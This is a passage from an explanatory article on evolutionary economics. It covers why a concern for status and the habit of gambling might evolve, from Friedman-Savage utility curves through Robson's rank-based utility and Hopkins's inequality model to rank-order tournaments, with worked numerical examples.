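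Losing in the model also has no consequence beyond childlessness. A player that nearly wins leaves no more offspring than one that ruins itself, so avoiding ruin brings no benefit unless the player wins. A moderate consolation prize would not necessarily stop H from spreading. Suppose that in groups of ten, losers with an outcome of at least 1 shared some of the ten offspring. A rare H player would get nothing when it drew 0.25. H could still enter a population of G players if the winner left more than three offspring, but not if the winner left fewer than three.

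The final condition is that everyone has to compete. In *Rent, Risk and Replication. Preference Adaptation in Winner-take-all Markets*, Wärneryd (1995) studied a population whose members can stay out of a risky contest. Risk-lovers specialize in the contest, but they use up resources worth the whole prize in competing, so they gain no lasting advantage over those who stay out. Many different attitudes to risk can then coexist.

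## Why evolution might produce a concern for status

The gamblers in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests don't need to care who comes first, but people seem to care about rank itself. They compare themselves with neighbors and colleagues even when nothing obvious depends on the result. Economists have proposed at least five reasons why selection might produce this concern. In most of their models, status means a person's rank in the distribution of wealth or consumption, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

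### Rank as a way to get other things

Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1992 that people can act as if they value rank even when they want only consumption and a good marriage. In their model, nobody can buy a spouse, but wealthier people marry wealthier partners. If the third-richest man has 80 coins and the second-richest has 85, six more coins would give the third-richest man more to spend and a better match. But his match would stay the same if every man gained six coins. Economists use the term reduced-form utility for the utility of wealth including the benefits of the status it brings.

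On this account, concern for relative wealth should disappear wherever relative wealth stops bringing benefits. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite found that a society could also sustain a custom in which children inherit their parents' rank. This custom removes the motive to save for a better match.

Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, discusses how to include the social environment in standard models without changing what people ultimately want. One reason to avoid changing these preferences is that a theorist can explain any behavior by adding a taste for it, a danger that Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, also points out.

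If rank reliably brought mates or food over many generations, selection could also have produced a direct liking for rank, just as it produced a liking for food. Robson uses this idea to explain the appeal of luxury goods. Most are too new for people to have evolved a taste for them, but people could have evolved a taste for the standing they bring long ago. Unlike the concern for rank in the marriage model, this inherited liking would persist even where rank no longer brought any benefit.

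### Other people's consumption as information

In *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (2004), Samuelson modeled individuals with incomplete information about their environment. He found that selection would build comparisons with others into their preferences to make up for the missing information, since a neighbor's success can show what is possible.

A foraging example shows how a concern for status could evolve. Each season is equally likely to be rich or poor, and a forager can't tell which it is. Staying near home yields 4 units of food. A long trip yields 7 in a rich season and nothing in a poor one, an average of 3.5, so a forager with no other information should stay home. Suppose a neighbor brings back a large haul 80% of the time in rich seasons and 20% of the time in poor ones. After a large haul, the season is rich with probability 0.8, and the long trip averages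 5.6 units. A forager who travels only after seeing a large haul averages 4.8 units overall, compared with 4 for one who ignores the neighbor. An inherited discontent at having less than the neighbors would lead to the same choice without calculation.

This explanation predicts that people compare themselves mainly with others who face similar conditions. A neighbor's lottery win should matter little because it provides no information about the season, although people following a crude inherited rule might respond to it anyway. The explanation also doesn't require people to care about rank itself, since they may learn enough from one well-informed neighbor.

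### Why limited perception makes utility relative

Robson's third explanation begins with the limits of the senses. An individual must choose between two options whose values come independently from the same distribution, but it can perceive each one only as "high" or "low". If one option seems high and the other low, it chooses correctly. If both seem the same, it guesses and is wrong half the time. Let *F* be the fraction of the distribution that lies below the threshold between low and high. Then

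probability of error = ½*F*² + ½(1 − *F*)²

The error rate is smallest, at 25%, when *F* is ½, so the best threshold is the median. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, nearly everything seems low and the error rate is 41%. A threshold that worked well in hard times would therefore work badly in prosperous ones, and selection should favor a scale that adapts.

With more thresholds, the best arrangement spaces them evenly by probability. Nine thresholds should be at the nine deciles, which divide the distribution into tenths, and this reduces the error rate to 5%. As the number of thresholds grows, errors disappear, but Robson and Robalino show that the utility of an outcome approaches its percentile rank, so utility remains relative to the distribution of outcomes.

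The exact link to rank depends on what selection minimizes. If large mistakes reduce the number of offspring more than small ones do, Robson finds that a single threshold should be at the average instead of the median. The average and the median differ widely when a few outcomes are very large, as with wealth.

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a model in which happiness has upper and lower limits and cannot register small differences. The best scale in their model measures success against a moving benchmark. Other people's success helps set that benchmark because it indicates what the individual could have achieved. This explanation therefore overlaps with the one based on information.

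Some neural evidence supports relative scales. Robson describes Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz's recordings of neurons in monkeys. Many neurons fired strongly at the signal for a monkey's second-favorite reward when the alternative was its third-favorite. When the alternative was its favorite, they responded to the second-favorite's signal only as weakly as they had to the third-favorite's. However, this comparison was between rewards offered to the same monkey, not between one monkey's rewards and another's.

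Utility that adapts to a person's own options produces a concern for status only with a further assumption. Robson and Robalino suggest that the choices people face may scale with the wealth or income around them. This would help explain the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people report more satisfaction than poorer ones, although there is less evidence that satisfaction rises as whole countries grow richer. In their simulation, a permanent improvement in outcomes raised average utility sharply at first, but utility then fell back to its original level.

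People may therefore pursue gains that won't make them happier for long. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson argue that this gap between expected and actual satisfaction may be useful. Robson and Robalino explain that, for example, one scale can be best for deciding whether to move to a new city and another for making choices after arriving.

### Visible differences that settle who yields

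A difference in wealth can also prevent conflict. Staab (2020), in *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, modeled pairs of individuals who do well only if one leads and the other follows, as when two hunters must agree on where to hunt. Suppose the leader gets 3 units of a social reward, such as influence or access to mates, and the follower gets 1. If both try to lead or both try to follow, neither gets anything.

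If nothing distinguishes the two individuals, the stable outcome is for each to try to lead three quarters of the time. Each then averages 0.75 units, less than even a follower gets when the two coordinate. If they can see who is richer and the poorer one always follows, they average 2 units each.

In Staab's model, everyone starts with the same wealth, so they can't use differences in wealth to coordinate. They create these differences by taking fair gambles. On their own, the gambles would lower average fitness, because fitness is a concave function of consumption, but better coordination more than makes up for this loss. If many members of the population kept their original wealth, they would often meet equals and again have to guess how to coordinate. Staab shows that the stable choices match those of someone whose utility depends on both consumption and rank.

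This reason to gamble differs from the one in winner-take-all contests because the losers also benefit from knowing when to yield. The convention can also be that the richer individual yields. Staab's 2023 revision, *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, includes both hierarchies and more egalitarian outcomes.

The explanation depends on human ancestors having had no easier way to coordinate. Staab notes that animals can use differences in size, or who arrived first, to settle a contest. If human ancestors usually had such cues, they had little need to gamble to create differences in wealth. Where the cues are missing, the model predicts the greatest concern for status in settings where failing to coordinate is especially harmful.

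### A concern for rank that changes what rivals do

Caring about relative payoff can also benefit a player if rivals can see it and back down. Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi analyzed games between a player who maximizes their own payoff and one who also cares about the other's payoff.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A status-seeking firm maximizes its own profit minus its rival's, while an ordinary firm maximizes only its own profit. Each firm knows the other's aim.

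| Firms | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary firms | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One ordinary, one status-seeking | 3 and 6 | 3 | 9 and 18 |
| Two status-seeking firms | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The status-seeker produces 6 units whatever its rival does. An ordinary rival that knows this maximizes its profit by cutting its output to 3, so the status-seeker earns 18 instead of 16. But when two status-seekers meet, they drive the price to zero. If firms meet at random in a large population and reproduce in proportion to profit, the population settles at about 18% status-seekers.

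The advantage disappears if the rival can't see what kind of firm it faces. When status-seekers are rare, an ordinary firm assumes that its rival is also ordinary and produces 4 units. A hidden status-seeker that produces 6 then earns 12, while the ordinary firm earns 8. The status-seeker would have earned 16 by being ordinary. In a small population, earning more than its rival might be enough, as it is for spite, but in a large one the status-seeker does worse than the many ordinary firms that earn 16.

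Visible preferences can also be faked. An impostor that looks like a status-seeker can make its rival cut output to 3, then produce 4.5 units and earn 20.25, more than a real status-seeker. As impostors spread, rivals have less reason to back down. Samuelson makes this objection in his 2004 talk and concludes that "all bets are off" once signals can evolve separately from preferences. Robson considers hidden preferences more plausible, and cites a result by Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya that when preferences are hidden, selection leads a population to behave as if everyone maximized fitness. This explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why a concern for status is hard to fake.

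### Evidence that relative income matters

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched average local earnings with survey responses from thousands of Americans, who were interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbors reported being less happy. A rise in neighbors' earnings lowered happiness by about as much as an equal fall in one's own income. The effect was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbors, which suggests that local prices alone do not explain it.

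People choose where to live, however, so an experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez (2012) emailed a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. They then surveyed employees who had and had not received the email, and more than 6,000 replied. Among employees paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, those who received the email were less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to say they would look for new ones. The email did not make better-paid employees more satisfied. Rank within the group mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

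The email changed what employees knew without changing anyone's pay, so lost income cannot explain the reaction. The fact that rank mattered fits a utility scale based on percentiles, but such a scale would also predict that better-paid employees would be somewhat pleased. The increase in job hunting fits the information account, since learning that colleagues earn more suggests that better pay is available. Neither study tests the commitment account, which requires a rival who acts differently after seeing that someone cares about status.

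Other evidence points to different explanations. Staab cites findings by Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia that relative income matters when people choose where to live, particularly if they are single. This is what one would expect if rank helps people find partners. A survey experiment, *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), found that most people cared about both their relative income and their relative consumption of particular goods, even insurance. Neighbors rarely see insurance, so it seems a poor way to settle who yields. More than one of these explanations could be true, and evidence about modern people cannot easily show which applied to their ancestors.

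### Whether the ancestral stories can be checked

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen criticizes how Robson explains the origin of utility functions. Robson's models show one imagined type beating another at well-defined problems, such as repeated choices between two gambles with unknown odds. Vromen objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced such problems or competed with the inflexible creatures that lose in the models. Selection might instead have produced specialized mental mechanisms and rules of thumb. Vromen grants that Robson's conclusions may still prove correct.

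The objection to models of utility in general applies at least as strongly to models of status. Five ancestral problems can each lead to a concern for rank, so the concern is weak evidence for any one of them.

Robson replies to the charge of telling "just-so" stories by arguing that models should be general and complete instead of fitted to one behavior. Samuelson was less confident in 2004. He hoped evolutionary reasoning would limit what theorists could assume about preferences, but said it was not yet clear that it did, and asked whether there was anything such models could not justify.

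Robson and Robalino answer with predictions that other approaches would be unlikely to suggest. One is that people should dislike shared risks more than independent ones, which experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino support. These results are evidence for the general method, but they don't show why people care about status.

Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet definitively explained the concern for status. Three of the twelve chapters in Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026) cover adaptive utility, the approach based on limited perception, and no chapter title mentions status.

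## Buying insurance and lottery tickets at once

Many people pay to remove a risk by buying insurance and also pay to take one on by buying lottery tickets. A concave utility curve can explain the insurance and a convex one can explain the tickets, but neither explains doing both. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a curve that is concave in some parts and convex in others. They had only a rough idea of why it would have this shape, and a concern for rank offers a more exact explanation.

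### Friedman and Savage's curve

Economists had long believed that each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the one before. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes Friedman and Savage on the consequence that someone who values money this way and maximizes average utility never accepts a fair bet. Alfred Marshall knew that people do bet, so he rejected utility maximization as an account of risky choices. Friedman and Savage kept utility maximization but dropped the assumption that each extra dollar is always worth less than the last.

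Their curve is concave at low wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at high wealth. A person near the top of the lower concave range buys insurance because a big loss would take away the dollars that matter most. The same person buys a lottery ticket because a big prize would raise their wealth through the convex range, where each dollar is worth more than the last. The upper concave range limits the appeal of larger jackpots, which helps explain why lotteries divide their takings among several prizes.

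Friedman and Savage also suggested that the concave stretches of the curve are "qualitatively different socio-economic levels" and the convex stretch is the transition between them (quoted in Buschena and Zilberman, 1992, *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels*). In their account, extra income has diminishing value when it leaves a worker in the same class and increasing value when it brings a higher class within reach. They claimed only that people choose as if they consulted such a curve, which is all that the evolutionary models require.

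### Markowitz's objections

Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that this curve implies people with middling incomes should accept large symmetric bets, which hardly any of them make. Suppose $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 have utilities of 20, 28 and 44. A person with $40,000 should then agree to toss a coin for $20,000, because the average utility of the two outcomes is 32, which is more than 28.

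The curve predicts even stranger behavior from someone just short of the upper class, who would accept a small risk of a disastrous fall in wealth in return for a nearly certain small gain. Such a person would not insure a house. The curve also implies that the very poor and the very rich never accept fair bets, although Markowitz observed that both gamble.

Fixing the curve to particular amounts of money causes two more problems. Ray and Robson (2012), in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*, note that behavior should then change markedly as a country grows richer and its people move along the curve. They also cite Friedman's 1953 point that people in the convex range should keep gambling until they end up much richer or much poorer, which would leave the middle range empty.

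In Markowitz's version, according to a University of Oxford summary of a talk on the subject, utility depends on how far a person's wealth departs from its customary level, and it has an upper and a lower limit. Because the curve shifts with customary wealth and steepens over small gains before it flattens, a cheap ticket can be attractive at any income. Losses also hurt more than equal gains please, so people refuse large symmetric bets. This fits the behavior better, but Markowitz chose the curve's bends to match the behavior and did not derive them from anything else.

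### How rank bends the curve

Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, derived the bends from a concern for status. Let *w* be a person's wealth and *F*(*w*) the fraction of the population with less. Reduced-form utility is then

*V*(*w*) = *U*(*w*, *F*(*w*))

In the simplest case, wealth and status contribute separately, so *U* = *u*(*w*) + *kF*(*w*). Here *u* is an ordinary concave curve and *k* measures how much the person cares about status. The slope of *F* is the density *f*(*w*), which measures how many people have about that much wealth. Differentiating twice gives

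*V*″(*w*) = *u*″(*w*) + *kf*′(*w*)

The term *u*″ is negative and makes the person cautious. The term *kf*′ is positive wherever the density is rising. There, more people are just above the person than just below, so the person passes more people by winning a bet than they fall behind by losing the same amount. If the density rises steeply enough, *V* is convex and the person accepts fair bets, even though *u* is concave everywhere.

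For example, let wealth range from 0 to 4, with a triangular density that rises from zero to a peak of 0.5 at a wealth of 1 and then falls to zero at 4. Its slope is 1/2 below the peak and −1/6 above it. If *u* = ln *w* and *k* = 8, then

*V*″ = 4 − 1/*w*² for wealth below 1

*V*″ = −4/3 − 1/*w*² for wealth above 1

*V* is therefore convex only between 0.5 and 1.

| Wealth | Share of people with less | *V* |
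|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 6.03 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.43 |
| 4 | 100% | 9.39 |

A person with 0.75 accepts a coin toss for 0.25 because its average utility is 0.90, against 0.84 for not betting. A win moves this person past 11% of the population, while a loss drops them behind only 8%. A person with 3 refuses a coin toss for 1 because its average utility is 7.71, against 8.43 for not betting. A win could move this person past at most 8% of the population, while a loss could drop them behind 25%.

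The same curve can also explain why someone would buy both insurance and a lottery ticket. Suppose a person has 0.4 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 0.3. Full insurance at the fair price of 0.03 raises average utility from −0.76 to −0.72. The person now has 0.37, and a ticket that costs 0.05 and pays 0.95 one time in 19 raises average utility again, to −0.71. *V* is concave around 0.37, so the person would refuse a small coin toss, but winning the lottery would take them past the stretch where *V* is convex. Anyone who has between about 0.32 and 1.27 would accept some fair gamble.

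If all wealth is ten times larger, the density spreads over a range ten times as wide, and its slope below the peak falls from 1/2 to 1/200. The convex range moves to between 5 and 10. The same people gamble, for ten times as much. With a logarithmic *u*, the match with the original case is exact, and no one has to redraw the curve by hand as a country grows richer.

In this example the gamblers are mostly poor, since even a wealth of 1.27 is below the median of about 1.55. An earlier version of the article, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1990), cites data suggesting that poorer people do spend a larger fraction of their wealth on lotteries.

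The size of lottery prizes fits the theory less well. The best gamble for anyone in the example leaves the winner with only 1.27. A person with 0.75 would refuse a fair ticket that costs 0.05 and offers one chance in 66 of reaching the top wealth of 4. Actual jackpots carry winners much further than the best gamble in the example does. They are easier to explain if utility is convex in status, so that a step near the top of the ranking is worth more than one near the bottom, but this adds an assumption about preferences. Real tickets also cost far more than their average winnings, and Ray and Robson concede that it is hard to explain why such long shots would be the only unfair gambles people take.

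Robson's curve changes as people gamble, because gambling changes the wealth distribution *F*. As people leave a crowded range of wealth, the density there flattens and the reason to gamble weakens. An equilibrium, in which nobody wants another fair bet, can therefore include a middle class, which answers Friedman's worry that the middle would vanish. A society shaped like a pyramid, with fewer people at each higher level of wealth, is also likely to be stable.

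### Why equality leads to gambling

A nearly equal distribution of wealth is never stable in Robson's model. When almost everyone has about the same amount, the density must rise very steeply somewhere, and *V* is convex there. Robson took the distribution of wealth as given and asked who would gamble. Ray and Robson modeled where the distribution comes from, with families that consume part of their wealth in each generation and invest the rest for their children.

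Investment in this model has diminishing returns, so poorer families earn a higher return and gradually catch up. Without gambling, consumption would become almost equal, so a tiny increase would lift one person above nearly everyone else.

Suppose that utility is √*c* + *s*, where *c* is consumption and *s* is status, and that everyone has a budget of 17/12. If nobody gambles, everyone ties with a status of 1/2, so each person's utility is √(17/12) + 1/2, or about 1.690. One person could then take a fair bet that wins 0.01 nine times in ten and loses 0.09 otherwise. They would come first after a win and last after a loss, so their expected status would rise to 0.9 and their expected utility to about 2.09.

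Everyone faces the same temptation, so consumption spreads out until further bets have no appeal. Over the whole range of outcomes, reduced-form utility must then be a straight line. If it were convex anywhere, people would gamble more, and if it were concave, they would gamble less. Ray and Robson show that the line has the same slope as √*c* at the lowest outcome, *a*, where status is 0. Therefore

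√*c* + *F*(*c*) = √*a* + (*c* − *a*) ÷ (2√*a*)

The gambles are fair, so the average outcome must equal the budget. With a budget of 17/12, *a* is 0.25, and

*F*(*c*) = (√*c* − 0.5)²

This fraction rises from 0 at a consumption of 0.25 to 1 at a consumption of 2.25. Adding √*c* to it gives a utility of *c* + 0.25, the required straight line. The curve is concave below 0.25 and above 2.25, so people would insure against outcomes outside this range while gambling within it.

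Average utility is 17/12 + 1/4, or 1.667, which is less than the 1.690 that everyone would have if nobody gambled. Average status is 1/2 either way, so the gambling only makes consumption uneven. People would be as well off without gambling and with a budget about 4% smaller as they are with it. But nobody gains by stopping alone, because a person who does so and consumes 17/12 for certain also has a utility of 1.667.

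Ray and Robson prove that the long-run outcome of their model is always inefficient in this sense, whether or not utility is concave in status. In each generation, families start with equal wealth, gamble over their consumption and leave their children equally wealthy, so the waste recurs. If investment instead has constant or increasing returns, richer families can keep their lead. In a special case where people care only about status, Ray and Robson find an equilibrium in which families keep their ranks and nobody gambles.

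Consumption here means lifetime consumption, and the gambles include career choices. Ray and Robson mention opening a restaurant, trying to become a professional basketball player and joining a drug gang at the lowest level. They acknowledge that people may choose such careers because they overestimate their chances, and the model cannot rule this out.

The shape of the gambles is also doubtful. In the example, median consumption is about 1.46, slightly above the average, but in actual distributions the average is above the median because a few people consume a great deal. Ray and Robson can reproduce the actual pattern if they assume that utility is convex in status, which would also help explain large jackpots.

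### When people can buy status

Gambling over status need not be wasteful if people can buy and sell status. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Iván Werning analyzed this case in 2005. An example shows why the result changes. Half the places in a society are high-status and half are low-status. Utility is the square root of consumption, multiplied by 1.5 for anyone in a high place. Everyone starts with 13 coins, and each person who takes a high place pays 5 coins to someone who accepts a low one.

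Without gambling, people in high places consume 8 coins and people in low places consume 18, and both have a utility of 4.24. If people first bet 10 of their 13 coins on a fair toss, the winners have 23 coins, pay 5 for a high place and consume 18. The losers have 3, receive 5 for taking a low place and consume 8. Utility is 6.36 for the winners and 2.83 for the losers. The average is 4.60, so before the toss everyone prefers to gamble.

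The gain comes from combining high status with high consumption, because in this example each makes the other more valuable. Robson's 1990 version contains the related result that when wealth and status complement each other this way, a suitable lottery can make everyone better off than a nearly equal distribution does. But the gambles people choose for themselves still tend to lower total utility, because winners don't compensate those they overtake. A tax on some bets could correct this.

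The two verdicts on gambling therefore depend largely on whether people who lose status receive compensation. Someone who buys a house in a prestigious district pays the seller for the address. The neighbors in Luttmer's survey received nothing when the people around them earned more, so the efficient case seems to describe that kind of comparison poorly.

### Unequal wealth and unequal rewards

Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found more willingness to take risks in more unequal countries. Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, points to this as evidence against the idea that equality leads to gambling, which predicts more gambling in more equal countries. To explain the finding, Hopkins distinguishes inequality in the wealth people start with from inequality in the rewards for finishing high or low.

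In Hopkins's model, people start with different amounts of wealth and can gamble before entering a contest for ranked rewards. The rewards might be social positions or marriage partners. Each person divides their wealth between competing and ordinary consumption. Richer people compete harder, so in equilibrium the ranking by reward matches the ranking by wealth. The increase in reward that comes with a little more wealth is

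density of people at that wealth ÷ density of rewards at that rank

If people are close together in wealth, a small gain moves a person past many others. If rewards are far apart, each place gained is worth more. Either condition makes the fraction larger and tends to make utility convex in starting wealth. Gambling therefore tends to fall when wealth is more unequal and rise when rewards are. Hopkins proves both effects for the poorest people, under some conditions on the utility function. For richer people, the results are less certain because everyone also changes how much they spend on competing.

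In Hopkins's example, utility is consumption to the power 0.4 times reward to the power 0.4, and wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5. If rewards are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, everyone is risk-averse. If they are spread between 0.1 and 0.9, people with wealth below 2.44, the poorest 36%, become risk-seeking. Hopkins reports that spreading wealth more widely, from 0.5 to 5.5, makes everyone risk-averse again, but under the paper's own formula the poorest 9% are still risk-seeking.

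The poorest people in this example are the keenest to gamble, whereas the very poorest are cautious in Friedman and Savage's account and in Robson's example. Hopkins argues that people who expect a very low reward are desperate to improve it, even if their wealth is high in absolute terms. A study of lottery sales in the United States found the highest demand at low incomes, which favors Hopkins's prediction over one that puts most gambling at middle incomes. But people may also buy tickets because they are poor in absolute terms, so the finding doesn't favor Hopkins's model over every alternative.

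Hopkins also finds that equality can last if rewards are equal enough. In an example with average wealth of 0.5, if rewards range from 0.1 to 0.9, people stop wanting to gamble only once wealth is spread between about 0.06 and 0.94. If rewards range only from 0.4 to 0.6, a spread from 0.33 to 0.67 is enough. Ray and Robson reached a more pessimistic result because status in their model always runs from 0 to 1, however similar people's consumption is.

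Together, the two effects can explain the survey results. A country with very unequal rewards has more gambling, and the gambling makes its wealth more unequal. Risk-taking and inequality then rise together, although unequal wealth on its own would discourage gambling. If countries instead differ mainly in starting wealth, the correlation should be negative. The model is therefore consistent with either result until someone measures rewards separately from wealth. Hopkins suggests doing this with differences in marriage customs, which change slowly.

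### Explanations that do not need rank

A person may gamble because they want something that can't be bought in parts. Suppose utility is the square root of the money a person has left, plus 10 if they own a workshop, which costs 100 coins. A person with 64 coins has a utility of 8. A fair ticket that costs 15 coins and pays 60 one time in four raises their average utility to 8.5, because a winner can buy the workshop. The same person would refuse a coin toss for 15 coins, because even if they won, they couldn't afford the workshop. The animal that needed 8 units of food to breed had the same kind of reason to gamble.

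Buschena and Zilberman generalize this idea to any good or condition that comes in steps, including home ownership, self-employment and staying out of bankruptcy. If the wealth needed to reach the next step is uncertain, the chance of reaching it rises smoothly with wealth, and the resulting utility curve can have Friedman and Savage's shape. Buschena and Zilberman call the steps "status levels," but the steps need not depend on anyone else's wealth. The explanation is weaker for people who can save or borrow toward the purchase, since they don't need to win the money.

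An alternative explanation is biological and depends on an animal's changing energy reserves. In 2015 Mallpress and co-authors modeled an animal that needs energy both to avoid starvation and to build up reserves for reproduction. Good and bad periods in its environment tend to last, so the options the animal meets help predict future conditions. A poor set of options suggests that food will remain scarce, which changes how much a given reserve is worth.

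Mallpress and co-authors found that such an environment can favor caution when losses are unlikely or gains are likely, and gambling when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. This pattern includes buying both insurance, which mostly covers unlikely losses, and lottery tickets, which offer unlikely gains. The animal has no rivals to compare itself with. Its attitude to risk depends on its present reserves and recent experience, so the model predicts that the same individual will choose differently at different times.

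A preference for long shots could also have evolved because successful families remained successful. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, call a risk heritable when a parent's good or bad luck passes to its offspring. For example, a forager might happen on an excellent technique and teach it to her children. Luck is independent across families, so no disaster strikes them all.

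In the main example, a gamble gives a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of a birth rate of zero, and nobody dies. If luck is not inherited, the population grows at the average rate of 0.5% a year, or by about 65% in a century. If children always keep their parent's rate, the lucky tenth of families multiplies 148-fold in a century and then makes up 94% of the population. The whole population grows nearly 16-fold, and its growth rate approaches 5% a year.

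The gamble can outgrow a safe option even if good luck is temporary. If individuals draw a new birth rate once a century on average, the gamble's long-run growth rate still exceeds 4%. It would outgrow a safe option with a birth rate of 1%, even though the gamble's average birth rate is only 0.5%. Long-run growth depends mostly on how high the best birth rate is and how long it lasts, and much less on the chance of getting it.

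Heller and Robson assume that birth rates rise with consumption, but by less and less. This makes most gambles over consumption unattractive. A gamble with a small chance of a very large gain can still be worth taking, because the lucky families multiply. The type that grows fastest is therefore averse to most risks but fond of long shots. Rare successes matter a great deal here, as they do with tail dominance in winner-take-all contests, but they don't require beating a rival.

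This theory fits jackpots better than Robson's simplest example does. But it holds only if ancestral luck lasted for long periods and people inherited a general taste for long shots that they now apply to lottery tickets.

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing other people's wealth while keeping a person's own wealth, the available bets and all prices the same. The person's willingness to gamble may change if rank matters, but it should not if the person is saving for a workshop or has inherited a fixed taste for long shots. Lottery-purchase experiments have begun to test this by changing whether participants feel poor compared with others.

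Estimating the shape of people's utility curves has been less informative. *Estimating Preferences Toward Risk* used prices of options on Dow Jones stocks and found support for curves with convex stretches, but it also supported Friedman and Savage's curve, Markowitz's and a later psychological one. Friedman and Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, reviewed 60 years of research and concluded that nobody had found a utility curve useful for predicting new choices. In one study they describe, more than 100 Indian farmers chose among bets of different riskiness. Only the farmers' luck in the experiment had a significant effect on their choices, and wealth, schooling, age and caste did not. The fitted curves also failed to predict which farmers would adopt new agricultural techniques.

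Friedman and Sunder propose studying the opportunities people face instead of searching for a fixed utility curve inside each person. The explanations based on rank and on indivisible purchases fit this proposal. Both start with an ordinary concave curve and derive the convex stretch from circumstances that researchers can observe, such as the distribution of wealth or the price of a workshop.

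## Risk-taking in contests with prizes for rank

Employers, sports bodies and research sponsors often set the prize for each rank in advance. A contestant who knows the prizes and the rivals can work out whether to gamble, without needing an inherited taste for risk. The choice depends mainly on whether the contestant expects to finish above or below the lowest rank that wins a prize.

### How a prize for rank replaces a wage

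A vice-president's pay may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen explained such jumps as prizes that motivate everyone who hopes for the promotion (*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, 1979; journal version 1981).

In their basic model, two workers each acquire some skill at a cost, and each one's output is that skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output earns *W*₁ and the other earns *W*₂, whatever the margin. When the two are equally skilled,

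gain from one more unit of skill = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

Here *g*(0) measures how likely a near tie is, and a little extra skill changes the result only in a near tie. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *g*(0) is 0.28, so an extra tenth of a unit of skill raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 3, it adds only 0.9 points.

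A firm that sells each unit for one coin could pay workers one coin per unit. To motivate risk-neutral workers equally well with prizes, it must set the prizes 3.5 coins apart in the first case and 10.6 in the second. Lazear and Rosen showed that workers then acquire the same skill under either scheme. A firm may prefer prizes if ranking workers is easier than measuring their output. Lazear and Rosen took the amount of luck as given and left for later the case where workers can change it.

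### Why the player behind wants more luck

A contestant's expected prize is the loser's prize, *W*₂, plus the difference between the prizes multiplied by the chance that the rival does worse. If the rival's results follow a bell curve, this payoff is convex below the rival's average and concave above it, so the player behind is on the convex part. The number of offspring follows the same pattern when success depends on the fraction of rivals beaten.

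Suppose the gap between the two players' averages is *d*, and their standard deviations are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. If their luck is independent, then

chance that the player behind wins = Φ(−*d* ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a gap of one unit, the chances are:

| Standard deviation of the player behind | Standard deviation of the leader | Player behind wins |
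|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 41% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |

The player behind raises their chance of winning by 14 percentage points by tripling their own standard deviation, without improving their average. If the leader took the same gamble instead, the rival's chance would rise by the same amount, so the leader does best by reducing the role of luck as much as possible. In this example, more luck never raises the trailing player's chance above 50%, because good and bad luck are equally likely under a bell curve.

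Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, also concluded that contestants who are weak because of low ability, a handicap or a poor earlier round should maximize the variability of their performance, while strong contestants should minimize it. An intermediate amount is sometimes best for those in between.

### When more than half the contestants win

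Equally able contestants may also want to gamble, depending on how many of them win. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, found that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half the contestants win, and a safer one when more than half do. If a tenth of the contestants win equal prizes, risk helps because an average performance falls short and a contestant needs an unusually good one. An average performance is enough if nine tenths win, so risk hurts by making an unusually bad one more likely.

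The next table shows one contestant's chance of winning a prize against a great many equals who all have a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of contestants who win | Own standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

The advice holds whatever the other contestants do. If only a tenth win and everyone doubles their standard deviation, each contestant again has a 10% chance of winning, but anyone who went back to a standard deviation of 1 would have a much lower chance. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler add that contestants should try to make their results less similar to their rivals' when there are few winners and more similar when there are many.

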